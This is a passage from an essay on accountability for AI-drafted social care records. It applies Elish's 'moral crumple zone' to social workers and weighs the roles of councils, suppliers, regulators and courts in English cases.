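One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another was the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand. In both cases people made serious mistakes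 that the design had helped to cause, but public accounts concentrated on the people.

Much of this applies to the social worker. She can't change the model, and she may not be able to change the prompt. A fluent summary doesn't warn her that a remark is missing, just as the panel light didn't warn the operators that the valve was open. She is also the last person to handle the text, so an investigator will find her name first.

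Other parts of the comparison fit badly, because the pilots had minutes to understand what was happening, whereas a social worker can usually replay the recording, reject the draft or write the note herself. If she has time to read an assessment but pastes it in unread, it is fair to blame her. It is also fair to blame the worker and manager in Victoria who missed the contradiction about the doll.

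Elish's idea is therefore most useful for judging who is at fault for a particular error. A worker is at fault if she skips a check that she had the time and means to do. If her caseload left no time for it, or the council had already deleted the audio, most of the fault lies with the council. She can't be expected to catch an interpreter's mistake in a language she doesn't speak, or a gender bias visible only across thousands of summaries. Blaming her for either would make her a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

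The test also requires evidence about who takes the blame in practice. In Victoria, the privacy regulator directed its order at the department rather than the worker, so the formal outcome, at least, was the reverse of a crumple zone.

### What employers, suppliers and regulators control

The council controls most of the conditions that make a signature meaningful: caseloads, training, templates, how long recordings are kept and whether anyone audits the results. Newcastle's published entry states that staff "retain full responsibility" for reviewing and acting on the output. More accurately, staff are responsible for each note, and the council is responsible for whether a competent person could check that note in the time available. If an audit found that reviewers routinely missed omissions, the council itself would have to act.

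Suppliers make promises that are hard to reconcile with this division. A Magic Notes leaflet for the public describes a tool that transcribes meetings "accurately and unbiasedly" and creates "a reliable record of every element of our conversation". A summary can't meet that description, though a full recording might. The leaflet gives the woman who reads it little reason to check her assessment for gaps, even though the social worker is told to check everything.

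It can also be hard to trace an error to one company. In Newcastle, Beam supplies the product, Deepgram's software turns speech into text with an OpenAI model as a backup, and another OpenAI model writes the summary. Outside companies manage these models, so an update could change what the summaries leave out even if nobody at the council has changed a setting. The contract terms that Newcastle describes mostly concern security, access and deletion. To give suppliers specific duties to answer for, councils could also require them to report error rates from tests on realistic social care recordings, give notice before changing a model and repeat the tests afterwards.

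The way regulators divide their work leaves AI products largely unexamined. Social Work England regulates individual social workers, not the software they use. The CQC regulates care providers and does not approve AI products, as VODG, a membership body for disability charities, points out. Instead, the CQC applies its existing standards to how providers choose, oversee and monitor these products. It accepts that accountability and liability "can be unclear" when things go wrong.

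Courts have first asked the person who submitted the text to answer for it. In *Cornwall County Council v M*, an independent social worker who had used Copilot had to account for her reports. In June 2025, the High Court in London went further in *Ayinde v Haringey* and a case heard with it, after lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. It referred the lawyers to their regulators, told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against the misuse of AI, and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether they had done so. A family court could reasonably ask a director of children's services whether they had taken such steps if their staff had filed an AI-drafted statement without reading it.
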